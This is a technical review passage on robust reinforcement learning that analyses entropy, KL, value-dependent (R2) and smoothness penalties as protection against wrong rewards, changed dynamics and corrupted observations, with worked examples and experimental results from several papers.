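Even the fixed KL set excludes some ordinary mistakes, because its limit prevents the average reward under the reference policy from falling. If the designers overrated the first action by 0.2 and got the second right, the true rewards of 0.8 and 0 lie outside the set. Letting the adversary also cut every reward by a constant, here 0.105, would include them. This doesn't change the best policy, but it lowers the guarantee from 0.620 to 0.515. Under these true rewards, the policy earns 0.585, whereas always taking the first action would earn 0.8. A KL penalty therefore protects against the worst mistake in the set but can still reduce the reward under a particular mistake.

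### A lower bound for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine also consider an adversary who changes the dynamics. They use a pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+H[s'\mid s,a],$$

where T is the number of steps, all rewards are positive and H is the entropy of the next state. Let J be the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy. Then

$$\min_{\tilde P}\,J(\pi;\tilde P,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\big(J(\pi;P,\bar r)\big),$$

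where P is the nominal dynamics and the minimum is over a set of changed dynamics P̃. They prove a similar bound for the plain reward, without the entropy term on the left.

The proof treats a change in dynamics as a change in reward. The expected reward under the new dynamics equals an average over trajectories under the old dynamics, with each trajectory weighted by how much more or less likely the new dynamics make it. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of each weight is a sum over steps, which has the same form as a change to the reward, so the earlier result applies.

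The step with the logarithm can weaken the guarantee a lot. If the agent receives 1 or 0.01 with equal probability, the average is 0.505, but the exponential of the average logarithm is only 0.1, even with no change in the environment. The guarantee also requires training on the pessimistic reward. Eysenbach and Levine note that calculating this reward requires knowing the dynamics, unless the environment is equally random everywhere. An agent trained on the ordinary reward gets a guarantee for a different reward function.

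The adversary's budget in this theorem is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a stronger entropy bonus allows for larger changes. Eysenbach and Levine report that robustness appears only with relatively large bonuses. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary training almost always hit the obstacle. The entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes and often went around it. Eysenbach and Levine present their method as a simple way to gain some robustness and don't claim it is the best.

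### Entropy over states

Since random actions don't guarantee varied routes, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bonus for state entropy. Let q(s) be the share of visits to state s, and let S be the number of states. Suppose the adversary may cut the reward by u(s) in each state, whatever the action, subject to

$$\frac1S\sum_s e^{u(s)/\tau}\le e^{\varepsilon/\tau}.$$

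The argument used for the KL penalty applies again, with states in place of actions and an even spread over states as the reference. It gives

$$\min_u\;\mathbb E[r-u]=\mathbb E[r]+\tau\big(H(q)-\ln S\big)-\varepsilon,\qquad u(s)=\tau\ln\big(S\,q(s)\big)+\varepsilon.$$

This matches the duality of Ashlag and colleagues. Their own set limits only the policy's average cut in each state, so it depends on the policy, but the cuts above reach the same worst case within a fixed set. (Their theorem and their summary table print different worst-case rewards, and both omit the term τ ln S. Without it, at ε = 0, the supposed worst case would never lower the average reward in any state.)

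With two states, τ = 1 and ε = 0, if an agent spends 90 per cent of its time in the first state, the adversary cuts the reward there by 0.59 and raises it by 1.61 in the other. The agent's expected loss is 0.37. To find the worst cuts for a policy-entropy bonus, the adversary needs to know only how the agent chooses actions within each state. For a state-entropy bonus, it needs to know how much time the agent spends in each state, which depends on the agent's behaviour in the whole environment. Ashlag and colleagues call the first adversary locally informed and the second globally informed.

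The temperature τ also affects how far the adversary can concentrate its cuts. With two states and ε = 0.5, an adversary that changes the reward in only one state can cut it by up to 0.5 as τ approaches zero, 0.83 at τ = 1, and 1 as τ grows without limit. A strong bonus is therefore better suited to large errors in a few places, and a weak one to small errors everywhere.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

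Ashlag and colleagues tested this distinction in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and in Pusher, a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck. They trained each method on the original task with 25 random seeds and evaluated every policy for 200 episodes. For each kind of bonus, they chose the largest strength that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5 per cent. The agents with a state-entropy bonus also had a policy-entropy bonus, because training was unstable without it.

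The MiniGrid agents learned to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid to a goal in the opposite corner. When a long wall blocked part of the grid, the agents with the state-entropy bonus clearly succeeded more often than the others. With seven obstacles scattered at random, both bonuses helped, but policy entropy alone did slightly better. When the goal moved to a random cell, which changes the reward instead of the dynamics, policy entropy did better than ordinary training, and adding state entropy helped further. State entropy also did much better in Pusher, where a barrier blocked the direct route to the goal.

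To separate the effects of the two bonuses, Ashlag and colleagues took an agent trained with both and trained it for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it handled the obstacle almost as well as before. This suggests that the variety of routes matters more than randomness in individual actions.

The tests favour state entropy in their choice of features. Ashlag and colleagues calculated the bonus from the agent's position and direction in MiniGrid and from the puck's position in Pusher, which matter most for avoiding walls. Designers who don't know what will change in a task may choose less useful features.

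Policy entropy worked less well here than in Eysenbach and Levine's similar experiment. Ashlag and colleagues argue that entropy usually spreads an agent's actions around a single route, whereas Eysenbach and Levine found that their agents took many routes. The strength of the bonus may explain the difference, since the 5 per cent rule could exclude the large bonuses that Eysenbach and Levine found necessary.

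Ashlag and colleagues also prove a lower bound for changed dynamics:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\,\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[r]\;\ge\;\exp\Big(\mathbb E_P[\ln r]+\tau\big(H(q)-\ln S\big)-\varepsilon\Big).$$

The bound doesn't explain the results with walls. It covers only changes in dynamics that keep a sum over states of (q(s)/q̃(s))^{1/τ} within a budget, where q̃ gives the visits after the change. If a wall covers a cell that the agent used to visit, q̃ is zero there and the sum is infinite, so no finite budget allows the wall. The MiniGrid reward is also zero everywhere except at the goal, so the average logarithm is minus infinity and the guarantee is zero. Eysenbach and Levine's set likewise excludes obstacles that block a previously possible movement. The evidence that entropy bonuses help with blocked routes is therefore experimental.

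Adding policy entropy at the same temperature lowers the bound without changing the set. Ashlag and colleagues don't conclude from this that policy entropy hurts, because the bound may be far from the true worst case and policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

### Limits of entropy penalties

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy penalty can be exactly equivalent to robustness against changed dynamics. Their proof covers every penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, and every set of changed dynamics that doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose every action in every state gives the same reward c. The agent then earns the same total under any dynamics, so the worst case is no worse than the nominal case and the penalty has to be zero. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it has to be zero for every other reward function too. The theorem doesn't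 rule out bounds, or penalties that depend on the reward, such as the value-dependent penalties in the next section.

Entropy bonuses can also expose an agent to rare disasters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 63.15 with a probability of 95 per cent and −1,000 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. Without an entropy bonus, the trained agent picks the safe action. With a bonus at τ = 1, it chooses each action about half the time, because their averages are nearly equal. Its average reward over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is then about −490, compared with 10 for the safe policy. This gap grows without limit if the disaster is made worse and the usual reward is raised to compensate. Ashlag and colleagues prove that such a task exists at every temperature, for state entropy as well as policy entropy. The reward function is correct in these tasks, so protection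 against wrong rewards does not reduce this risk.

State entropy is harder to measure than policy entropy or reward. Ashlag and colleagues estimate it from the distances between visited states, and the error shrinks as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of rollouts (complete runs of the policy) and D is the number of dimensions. The error in the average reward shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts for the average reward, but about 1,000 times as many for state entropy in ten dimensions.

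Estimating entropy from a single rollout can also reward the wrong behaviour. The agent gets the highest score by following one winding path that visits many states, so it learns a fixed detour instead of a variety of routes. In Pusher, state entropy's advantage over policy entropy became uncertain when each estimate used only four rollouts, and with few rollouts state entropy could do worse. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so developers wouldn't notice the problem unless they also tested the agent with obstacles.

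### Rewards that rank policies identically

Some changes to a reward function can't mislead an agent. Reward shaping adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), which leaves only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

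In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) argue that an adversary wastes effort on such changes. They pick one representative from each group of rewards that differ only by shaping, and prove that this leaves the worst case unchanged if Φ is zero at the start. In a MiniGrid experiment with an explicit adversary, a substantial part of the ordinary adversary's updates made no difference to the ranking. Removing that part led to policies with a higher worst-case return.

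For entropy and KL penalties, they train a neural network to estimate Φ, subtract the shaping from the reward and then run PPO with the usual penalty. They prove that the link to the worst case remains exact. The table gives average returns under the original reward, with the standard method first and their method second. The averages are from five seeds, with 100 test episodes per policy.

| Task | Entropy penalty | KL penalty |
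|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 / 3,215 | 2,882 / 3,249 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 / 3,386 | 2,677 / 3,577 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 / 1,626 | 1,583 / 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 / 506 | 373 / 418 |
| Seaquest (video game) | 604 / 832 | 616 / 840 |
| Adroit Pen (robot hand) | 4,240 / 5,085 | 4,434 / 6,087 |

These gains can't come from a more robust objective, because subtracting the shaping changes every policy's penalised return by the same constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. The method must instead make that policy easier to learn, and Liu and colleagues report faster convergence. The low scores on HalfCheetah also suggest that the standard agents were far from optimal. Plain PPO scored 4,758 there in Lee and Yoon's experiments, although their settings may have differed.

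Liu and colleagues also trained walking robots with random changes to the reward that could reward moving backwards, then scored them on the original reward. On Walker2d with the largest changes, their method scored −188 and the standard entropy penalty scored −260. As they added the removed shaping back to the reward, the score fell steadily to −260, which supports their explanation. Subtracting shaping based on a random Φ instead gave −226, with a wide margin of error. Both main methods had scored around 3,000 without the reward changes, so neither agent was still walking forwards successfully.

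## Penalties that replace worst-case planning under uncertain dynamics

A penalty that depends only on the policy can at best bound the harm from changed dynamics. Derman and colleagues obtain an exact formula by letting the penalty depend on the value function as well. This formula makes planning for the worst case almost as fast as ordinary planning. However, it assumes an adversary that can choose transition probabilities that don't sum to one, and the evidence that the penalty makes agents more robust comes from small tasks.

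### Planning for the worst case one state at a time

To evaluate a policy in a robust MDP with uncertainty set 𝒰, a planner repeats the Bellman update with a minimum over 𝒰:

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal U}v)(s)=\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The minimum depends on the current guess v, so the planner has to solve a new minimisation for every state in every round. With 100 states and 60 rounds, that makes 6,000 minimisations.

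Updating each state separately gives the right answer only if the adversary's options in one state don't depend on its choices in the others, a property called rectangularity. Suppose a robot crosses a floor of unknown friction. A slippery floor might be worst for it in one place and a sticky floor in another, but the real floor has the same friction everywhere. To find the worst case, the planner would have to consider the whole floor at once. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves them all in reasonable time. A rectangular set of possible dynamics lets the adversary choose the friction separately in every state, which makes the problem manageable but the plan more pessimistic.

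A rectangular uncertainty set can have a separate budget for each action in a state, or one budget that all the actions share. As with uncertain rewards, randomising over actions can help only if they share a budget.

### A penalty on the policy and the values

Suppose that in each state the adversary may cut the rewards by a vector of Euclidean length at most ρ, and may add to the transition probabilities a table D(a, s′) of length at most β. The reward cuts lower the update by at most ρ‖π_s‖, as in the previous section. The change in dynamics alters it by

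$$\gamma\sum_{a,s'}D(a,s')\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v(s').$$

This is γ times the inner product of D with a table whose entries are π(a | s)v(s′). The squared entries of that table add up to ‖π_s‖²‖v‖², so its length is ‖π_s‖‖v‖. The dual-norm identity then gives the worst case:

$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal U}v)(s)=(T^\pi v)(s)-\|\pi_s\|\big(\rho+\gamma\beta\|v\|\big).$$

The update on the right uses only the nominal rewards and dynamics. Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularised, or R2, MDP because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. For other norms, the formula uses their dual norms, and for uncertainty sets that aren't balls, it uses support functions.

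Suppose a state has one action with a reward of 1, after which the agent moves with equal probability to one of two states worth 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. With ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.145, so the target falls to 4.005. If the state had two such actions and the agent chose between them evenly, the penalty would fall to 0.103, because the adversary would have to divide its budget between them.

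The penalty depends on the reward through v, so the impossibility theorem for entropy penalties doesn't apply to it.

### Probabilities that don't sum to one

In the example, the adversary does the most damage by changing the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.494, 0.492), which sum to 0.986. The agent therefore has a 1.4 per cent chance of moving to no state at all and earning nothing more, which can't happen in a real MDP.

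The losses compound over time. Suppose an environment has 25 states and every action earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent's value is 10 whatever the dynamics. The R2 formula with β = 0.01 and no reward uncertainty gives 6.9, because the adversary removes 5 per cent of the probability at every step.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, correct this by requiring the changes for each action to sum to zero. Subtracting a constant ω from every value then makes no difference to the damage, so the bound holds with ‖v − ω‖ in place of ‖v‖. The best choice of ω gives the exact penalty:

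$$\|\pi_s\|\big(\rho+\gamma\beta\,\kappa(v)\big),\qquad \kappa(v)=\min_{\omega}\Big(\sum_{s'}(v(s')-\omega)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The minimum is at the mean of the values, so κ measures their spread. For the values 3 and 4, κ is 0.71, while the length of the vector (3, 4) is 5. The penalty falls from 0.145 to 0.106 and the target rises to 4.044. The worst-case probabilities are now (0.507, 0.493), which are valid. In the environment where every action earns 1, κ is zero and the value is correctly 10.

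If all valid dynamics within the radius are allowed, the uncorrected R2 penalty is therefore an upper bound on the loss in value they can cause. The value it assigns to a policy is still a guaranteed minimum, but it can be far too low. In tests by Derman and colleagues, the gap between the R2 values and those from a robust solver grew with the transition radius. They attribute this partly to the invalid probabilities and partly to the solver's errors.

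Kumar and colleagues also work out the best policy when actions share a budget. With Euclidean limits, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to how far its nominal target exceeds the robust value of the state, and no probability if its target is below that value. Suppose three actions have nominal targets of 4.15, 4.10 and 4.00, and the adversary's combined budget, ρ + γβκ(v), is 0.106. The robust value is 4.054, so the agent takes the first action 68 per cent of the time, the second 32 per cent and the third never. An entropy bonus would give all three actions some probability.

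### How large the radius can be

The R2 updates are sure to converge only if the transition radius is small enough. With S states, Derman and colleagues require

$$\beta<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt S}.$$

For 25 states, this allows a radius of up to 0.022 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.002 at γ = 0.99. For 10,000 states, the limits are 0.0011 and 0.0001. An agent that plans far ahead in a large environment can therefore protect itself only against tiny changes.

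This limit also results from the invalid probabilities. A table of changes with Euclidean length β can raise an action's total probability from 1 to 1 + β√S, where S is the number of states. When γ times this total reaches 1, discounting no longer shrinks the errors from one update to the next. Limiting the sum of absolute changes instead of the Euclidean length removes the dependence on S. Kumar and colleagues' correction keeps the total at 1, so the updates converge as fast as ordinary ones.

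Derman and colleagues also need the update to be monotone, which means that raising the value of one state never lowers the target for another. They use this to prove that the policy their method finds is the best one. Their condition is

$$\beta\le\min_{u,w}\;\sum_{a,s'}u(a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s'),$$

where u and w range over vectors of length one with no negative entries. They describe its meaning as unclear, but it has a simple one. The entries of each vector sum to at least 1, so the right side can't be less than the smallest transition probability in the state. Putting all the weight of u and w on that transition reaches this minimum. The condition therefore requires the radius to be no larger than the smallest nominal probability, which is exactly what prevents the adversary from making a probability negative.

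If any nominal transition has probability zero, no positive radius satisfies the condition. Such transitions are common in practice. In a grid world, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell but can't jump across the grid. Suppose the earlier example has a third state that the agent can't reach from the current one. If the third state is worth 0, the target is still 4.005. If it is worth 12, the length of v rises from 5 to 13 and the target falls to 3.933. The target falls because the adversary has given the unreachable state a negative probability, so raising that state's value lowers the current state's target.

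When a probability is zero, the updates still converge and the guaranteed minimum still holds, but the theorem that the resulting policy is optimal no longer applies. This limitation affects the grid worlds where Derman and colleagues tested their method.

Kumar and colleagues exclude impossible transitions from the uncertainty set, so κ measures the spread only over states that can follow the current one. They still need a radius small enough to keep the probabilities of the possible transitions from becoming negative. If an action has two possible outcomes with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, the radius can be at most 0.014. If an action has only one possible outcome, the adversary can't change the transition probabilities.

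Wang and Zou avoided this problem in 2021 by replacing the ball around the nominal dynamics with a different set. With a fixed probability R, the adversary may send the agent to any state, and otherwise the nominal dynamics apply. The penalty is γR times the difference between the expected next value and the lowest value of any state. It is valid for every R from 0 to 1, even when the nominal dynamics are deterministic. The drawback is that the adversary can send the agent to states that the agent could never reach in a single step.

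### Savings in computing time

Derman and colleagues timed ordinary, R2 and robust planning on a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10 in one cell and 1 in another. Full planning used modified policy iteration, which alternates between choosing the best policy for the current values and updating the values for that policy. They also timed versions that learn from experience on a 10-by-10 grid and on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the average times.

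| Task | Ordinary | R2 | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy, 5-by-5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Full planning, 5-by-5 grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning step, 10-by-10 grid | 1.2 μs | 7.7 μs | 30,000 μs |
| One learning step, Cartpole (neural network) | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

On the small grid, R2 planning was almost 4,000 times as fast as robust planning. Updating the values four times between policy changes, instead of once, reduced the robust planner's time to 98.1 seconds, still more than 3,000 times as long as R2 took. In the neural-network version, an R2 step took about a tenth as long as a robust step.

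The large speedup on the grids depends on the baseline. The robust planner used a general-purpose solver for each minimisation. Derman and colleagues cite specialised algorithms by Ho and co-authors for limits on the sum of absolute changes. An update with these algorithms takes longer than an ordinary one only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so a comparison with them would probably show a far smaller speedup.

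The planning test also used very small radii, 0.001 for rewards and 0.00001 for transitions. At these settings the penalty lowers a state's value by at most about 0.015, while the best goal is worth 10. The test therefore shows that the formula is fast, but not that it gives useful protection.

With Euclidean limits, Kumar and colleagues' correction adds little computing time. On random problems with 10 to 100 states, it took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long as ordinary planning. Linear programming took more than 1,400 times as long as ordinary planning even on the smallest problems, though that test limited the sum of absolute changes instead. Less common norms need a numerical search for the penalty. With the ℓ10 norm, the correction took 3 to 6 times as long as ordinary planning when each action had its own budget, and 33 to 78 times as long when actions shared one.

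### Agents in changed physics

An agent that doesn't know the nominal dynamics can use the penalty in q-learning, which estimates the value q(s, a) of each action from experience. After a move from s to s′, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{b}q(s',b)-\rho-\gamma\beta\|v\|,\qquad v(s)=\max_b q(s,b).$$

Derman and colleagues prove that this converges to the R2 solution when each action has its own budget, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size suitably.

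In tests on a 10-by-10 grid, a rover had to reach a goal without hitting a rock, and shorter routes carried more risk. The rover trained without random moves, then faced more and more of them in testing. The R2 and robust agents performed similarly, and both lost less reward than the ordinary agent.

With a neural network, the agent can't list the values of all states, so it estimates ‖v‖ from a random batch of past experiences and smooths the estimate over time. Derman and colleagues trained ordinary, robust and R2 agents, with five random seeds each, on three standard control tasks, Cartpole, Acrobot (swinging a two-part arm upwards) and Mountaincar (rocking a weak car back and forth to climb a hill). They then varied two physical properties in each task.

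The R2 agents did about as well as the robust ones, and both usually did better than the ordinary agents. However, all three performed similarly when the mass of the pole in Cartpole changed. In Mountaincar, the R2 agents did much better than the others when gravity changed, but they had also done better before the change. In another test, the physics changed suddenly after 20 steps, and the R2 and robust agents again did better than the ordinary ones as the change became larger.

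The robust objective probably doesn't explain these gains. The neural-network agents used the same two radii, both 0.0001, for every state and action, so the formula subtracts the same amount from every target in a batch. Once the values have converged, this is equivalent to a constant penalty per step. In Cartpole, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, so a small penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies. In Acrobot and Mountaincar, the reward is -1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, so the ranking doesn't change there either. Exact training with the R2 penalty would therefore lead to the same best policy as ordinary training. The differences must come from how the agents learned, perhaps because the estimated penalty varied from batch to batch.

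The rover's results raise the same question. A fee for each step should, if anything, make the short and risky routes more attractive.

The penalty can change which policy is best if the radii reflect what the designers know. Suppose the action in the first example, with a nominal target of 4.15 and a penalised target of 4.005, competes with a familiar action worth 4.10 whose rewards and dynamics are certain. Ordinary planning chooses the unfamiliar action, but R2 planning chooses the familiar one. With Kumar and colleagues' correction, equal radii can also change the best policy if the planner excludes impossible transitions, because the penalty is then larger in states where the possible next states differ greatly in value, such as those beside a cliff.

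Choosing suitable radii is harder with neural networks. The estimated norm is the square root of the sum of squared values over the batch, so a batch four times as large roughly doubles the penalty. The same radius can therefore represent different amounts of uncertainty, none of which corresponds directly to a physical change such as a heavier pole or stronger gravity. Derman and colleagues also leave open how to use the full penalty in policy-gradient methods, where the gradient of the penalty depends on the gradient of the values and vice versa.

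### Dynamics estimated from data

The R2 formula requires the nominal dynamics, which in practice have to be estimated. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a separate set of transition probabilities p̂_i from each of n runs of a policy. These estimates form a distribution over possible dynamics, and the adversary may replace this distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance α.

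Their bound uses the fact that a small change in the dynamics can change the value only by a limited amount. If the distance is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities and no reward exceeds R_max in size, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v^\pi_{\hat p_i}(s)\;\ge\;v^\pi_{\text{worst}}(s)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v^\pi_{\hat p_i}(s)-\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.9 and the highest possible value of a state is 10. With γ = 0.99, the penalty rises to 99 and the highest possible value is 100, so the guarantee is almost useless. The penalty can certify a minimum value for a policy, but because it is the same for every policy, it can't help to find a more robust one.

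Derman and Mannor explain that they get only a bound because they restrict the adversary to valid transition probabilities. Without this restriction, the worst case could reach the bound but would no longer describe an MDP. The later R2 formula is exact because it omits this restriction.

They also prove that, if the radius is large enough, a policy's worst-case value is with high probability no higher than its average value under the true distribution of dynamics. The required radius shrinks as n^(−1/(SA)), where n here is the number of observed transitions, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For a grid with 25 cells and four actions, halving the radius takes about 10³⁰ times as much data. They suggest experiments as future work.

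### Uncertainty shared between states

Rectangular sets poorly describe the uncertainty in the physics tests above. A pole has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular adversary can in effect make it heavy in one state and light in the next.

An adversary that changes the rewards can lower the return much more with a separate budget for each state than with a single budget for the whole reward table. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is μ·r, and with a single budget ρ, the worst-case return is μ·r − ρ‖μ‖ by the dual-norm identity. Suppose a policy that never randomises spreads its visits evenly over 100 states, with γ = 0.9. The discounted visits add up to 10, or 0.1 for each state, so ‖μ‖ is 1 and the adversary can lower the return by ρ. With a separate budget of ρ in every state, it could lower the return by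 10ρ.

The shared budget is less pessimistic, but its penalty depends on the agent's visits across the whole environment, so a planner can't calculate it one state at a time. Derman and colleagues criticise Husain and colleagues' penalties on visits for the same reason. Shared uncertainty about the dynamics is harder still to handle, because changing the dynamics also changes the visits.

Some kinds of shared uncertainty are easier to handle. Derman and colleagues cite Mannor and co-authors (2012, 2016) and Goyal and Grand-Clément (2022), who studied particular uncertainty sets that link the dynamics in different states. Kumar and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is optimal for the set that Goyal and Grand-Clément studied.

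In 2022, Zhang and co-authors applied the R2 technique to dynamics that depend on a few uncertain parameters, which lie in a single ball shared by all states and actions. This is closer to the uncertainty that comes from an unknown mass or friction. However, Derman and colleagues point out that this work doesn't prove that the penalised values equal the worst-case ones.

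## Smoothness penalties for agents with corrupted observations

An agent can fail when its observations are slightly wrong, even if the rewards and dynamics are the same as in training. A common remedy is to penalise a policy whose actions change when the observation changes slightly. The penalty is derived from an upper bound on how much return the agent can lose because of corrupted observations. This bound is usually very loose, so the evidence for the penalty is mostly experimental.

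### Changing what the agent sees

A car that plans its route by GPS may hit a wall because the reading is a few metres off. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe such errors with a state-adversarial MDP. In each state s, the adversary picks an observation ŝ from a set B(s) of nearby states. The agent draws its action from π(· | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. For a fixed policy, the worst-case values satisfy

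$$\tilde v(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s')\Big].$$

Repeated updates converge to these values. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are the observations it shows the agent.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Action 2 is correct in the first state, and action 1 is correct in the other two. A policy that always chooses correctly has a value of 100, but an adversary that can show any state in place of any other can make it choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to 0. Choosing at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. Always taking action 1 has a value of 0 from the first state and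 100 from the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this example, no policy based only on the current observation is best from every starting state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has such a policy.

### A bound on the lost return

Under attack, the agent behaves as if it were following a different policy. Known results limit how far the returns of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are close. Let TV be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The bound is then

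$$\max_s\big[v^\pi(s)-\tilde v(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathrm{TV}(\pi_s,\pi_{\hat s}).$$

Zhang and colleagues give α = 2R_max(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²), where R_max is the largest absolute reward. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct this to 2R_max/(1 − γ)².

The example of a robot on a ledge shows that the correction is necessary. The robot earns 1 per step on the ledge and −1 per step from the moment it falls. It never steps off when it sees its true position, but it steps off 0.1 per cent of the time when it sees the adversary's version. With γ = 0.9, the attack lowers the robot's value from 10 to 9.802. This loss of 0.198 exceeds the bound of 0.182 given by the original constant but is within the corrected bound of 0.2.

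The corrected bound is almost exact on the ledge, but elsewhere it can be far too high. If stepping off led to a floor with the same reward, the attack would cause no loss, even though the policy and its TV distance would be unchanged. A penalty that depends only on the policy therefore cannot equal the loss in both environments. In the three-state example, the TV distance is 1 and the bound is 20,000, but the true loss is 100. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no attack can reduce the return by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the TV distance under the worst observation is below 0.01.

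In training, Zhang and colleagues replace the TV distance with the KL divergence, since TV is at most √(KL/2). For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed covariance Σ, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

summed over the states that the agent visits. If the worst observation moves a one-dimensional mean action by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is 0.08. For small radii, the penalty resembles the input-gradient penalties for classifiers. A tuned weight takes the place of α.

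Gradient ascent can't find the inner maximum if it starts at the true state, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the change in the network's output.

### Results from 2020

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to PPO and let the adversary change each normalised input by up to 0.075 (0.05 on Walker2d). The table lists average returns for plain PPO, then for penalised PPO with the noisy search.

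| Task | No attack | Attack that maximises the change in action | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 3,523 | 1,505 / 2,997 | 734 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 4,912 | 4,469 / 4,756 | 914 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 6,624 | 1,140 / 6,586 | 884 / 6,074 |

These results come from single agents, but at least 15 further training runs per method gave the same ranking under attack. The clearest gain without an attack was on Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and is hard to train. With another algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the penalty raised the unattacked return from 1,487 to about 2,200 on Ant and from 1,870 to between 3,318 and 4,540 on Walker2d. It slightly lowered the return on Hopper.

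Training on attacked observations did much worse. PPO agents that faced attacks in half of their training steps earned only 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2d, even without an attack at test time. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. The effects of attacks accumulate over an episode, so strong attacks can make a task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while training on weak attacks adds little robustness.

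Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, proposed nearly the same penalty for a different reason. They argue that physical systems change smoothly, so good policies for them should be smooth too, and that excluding abrupt policies gives the agent fewer to search through. They added the penalty to DDPG and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and trained ten agents per method for 500,000 steps. On all four tasks, the penalised TRPO agents earned more reward on average than the ordinary ones after the same number of steps, and their results varied less between runs. The worst runs improved most on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, while the best runs improved most on Ant.

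In both studies, the researchers tuned the new penalty but kept published or default settings for everything else, which may account for some of the gain in ordinary return. Shen and colleagues also tested their agents with altered observations on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. The penalised agents lost reward more slowly as the alterations grew, whether random or adversarial.

### Weak and strong attacks

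Shen and colleagues tested against an adversary that chose the observation that changed the action most, and their penalty reduces this change. Zhang and colleagues' results show that such a test can make a vulnerable agent look robust. On Walker2d, this attack lowered the return of plain PPO by only 3 per cent, while another attack, Robust Sarsa, lowered it by 80 per cent. Robust Sarsa learns how valuable each action is for the finished policy, then looks for an observation that leads to a bad action. Testing with random noise is even less informative. On Humanoid, noise did not lower plain PPO's return, but the strongest attack lowered it by 83 per cent.

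The worst adversary is the solution to an ordinary MDP, so reinforcement learning can also train an attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced this approach, known as SA-RL. Andam and colleagues used it along with Robust Sarsa and a third learned attack, PA-AD. On Walker2d, their agent with the 2020 penalty earned 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the most damaging attack. Zhang and colleagues had reported 2,468 for the same radius. The two groups trained different agents, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

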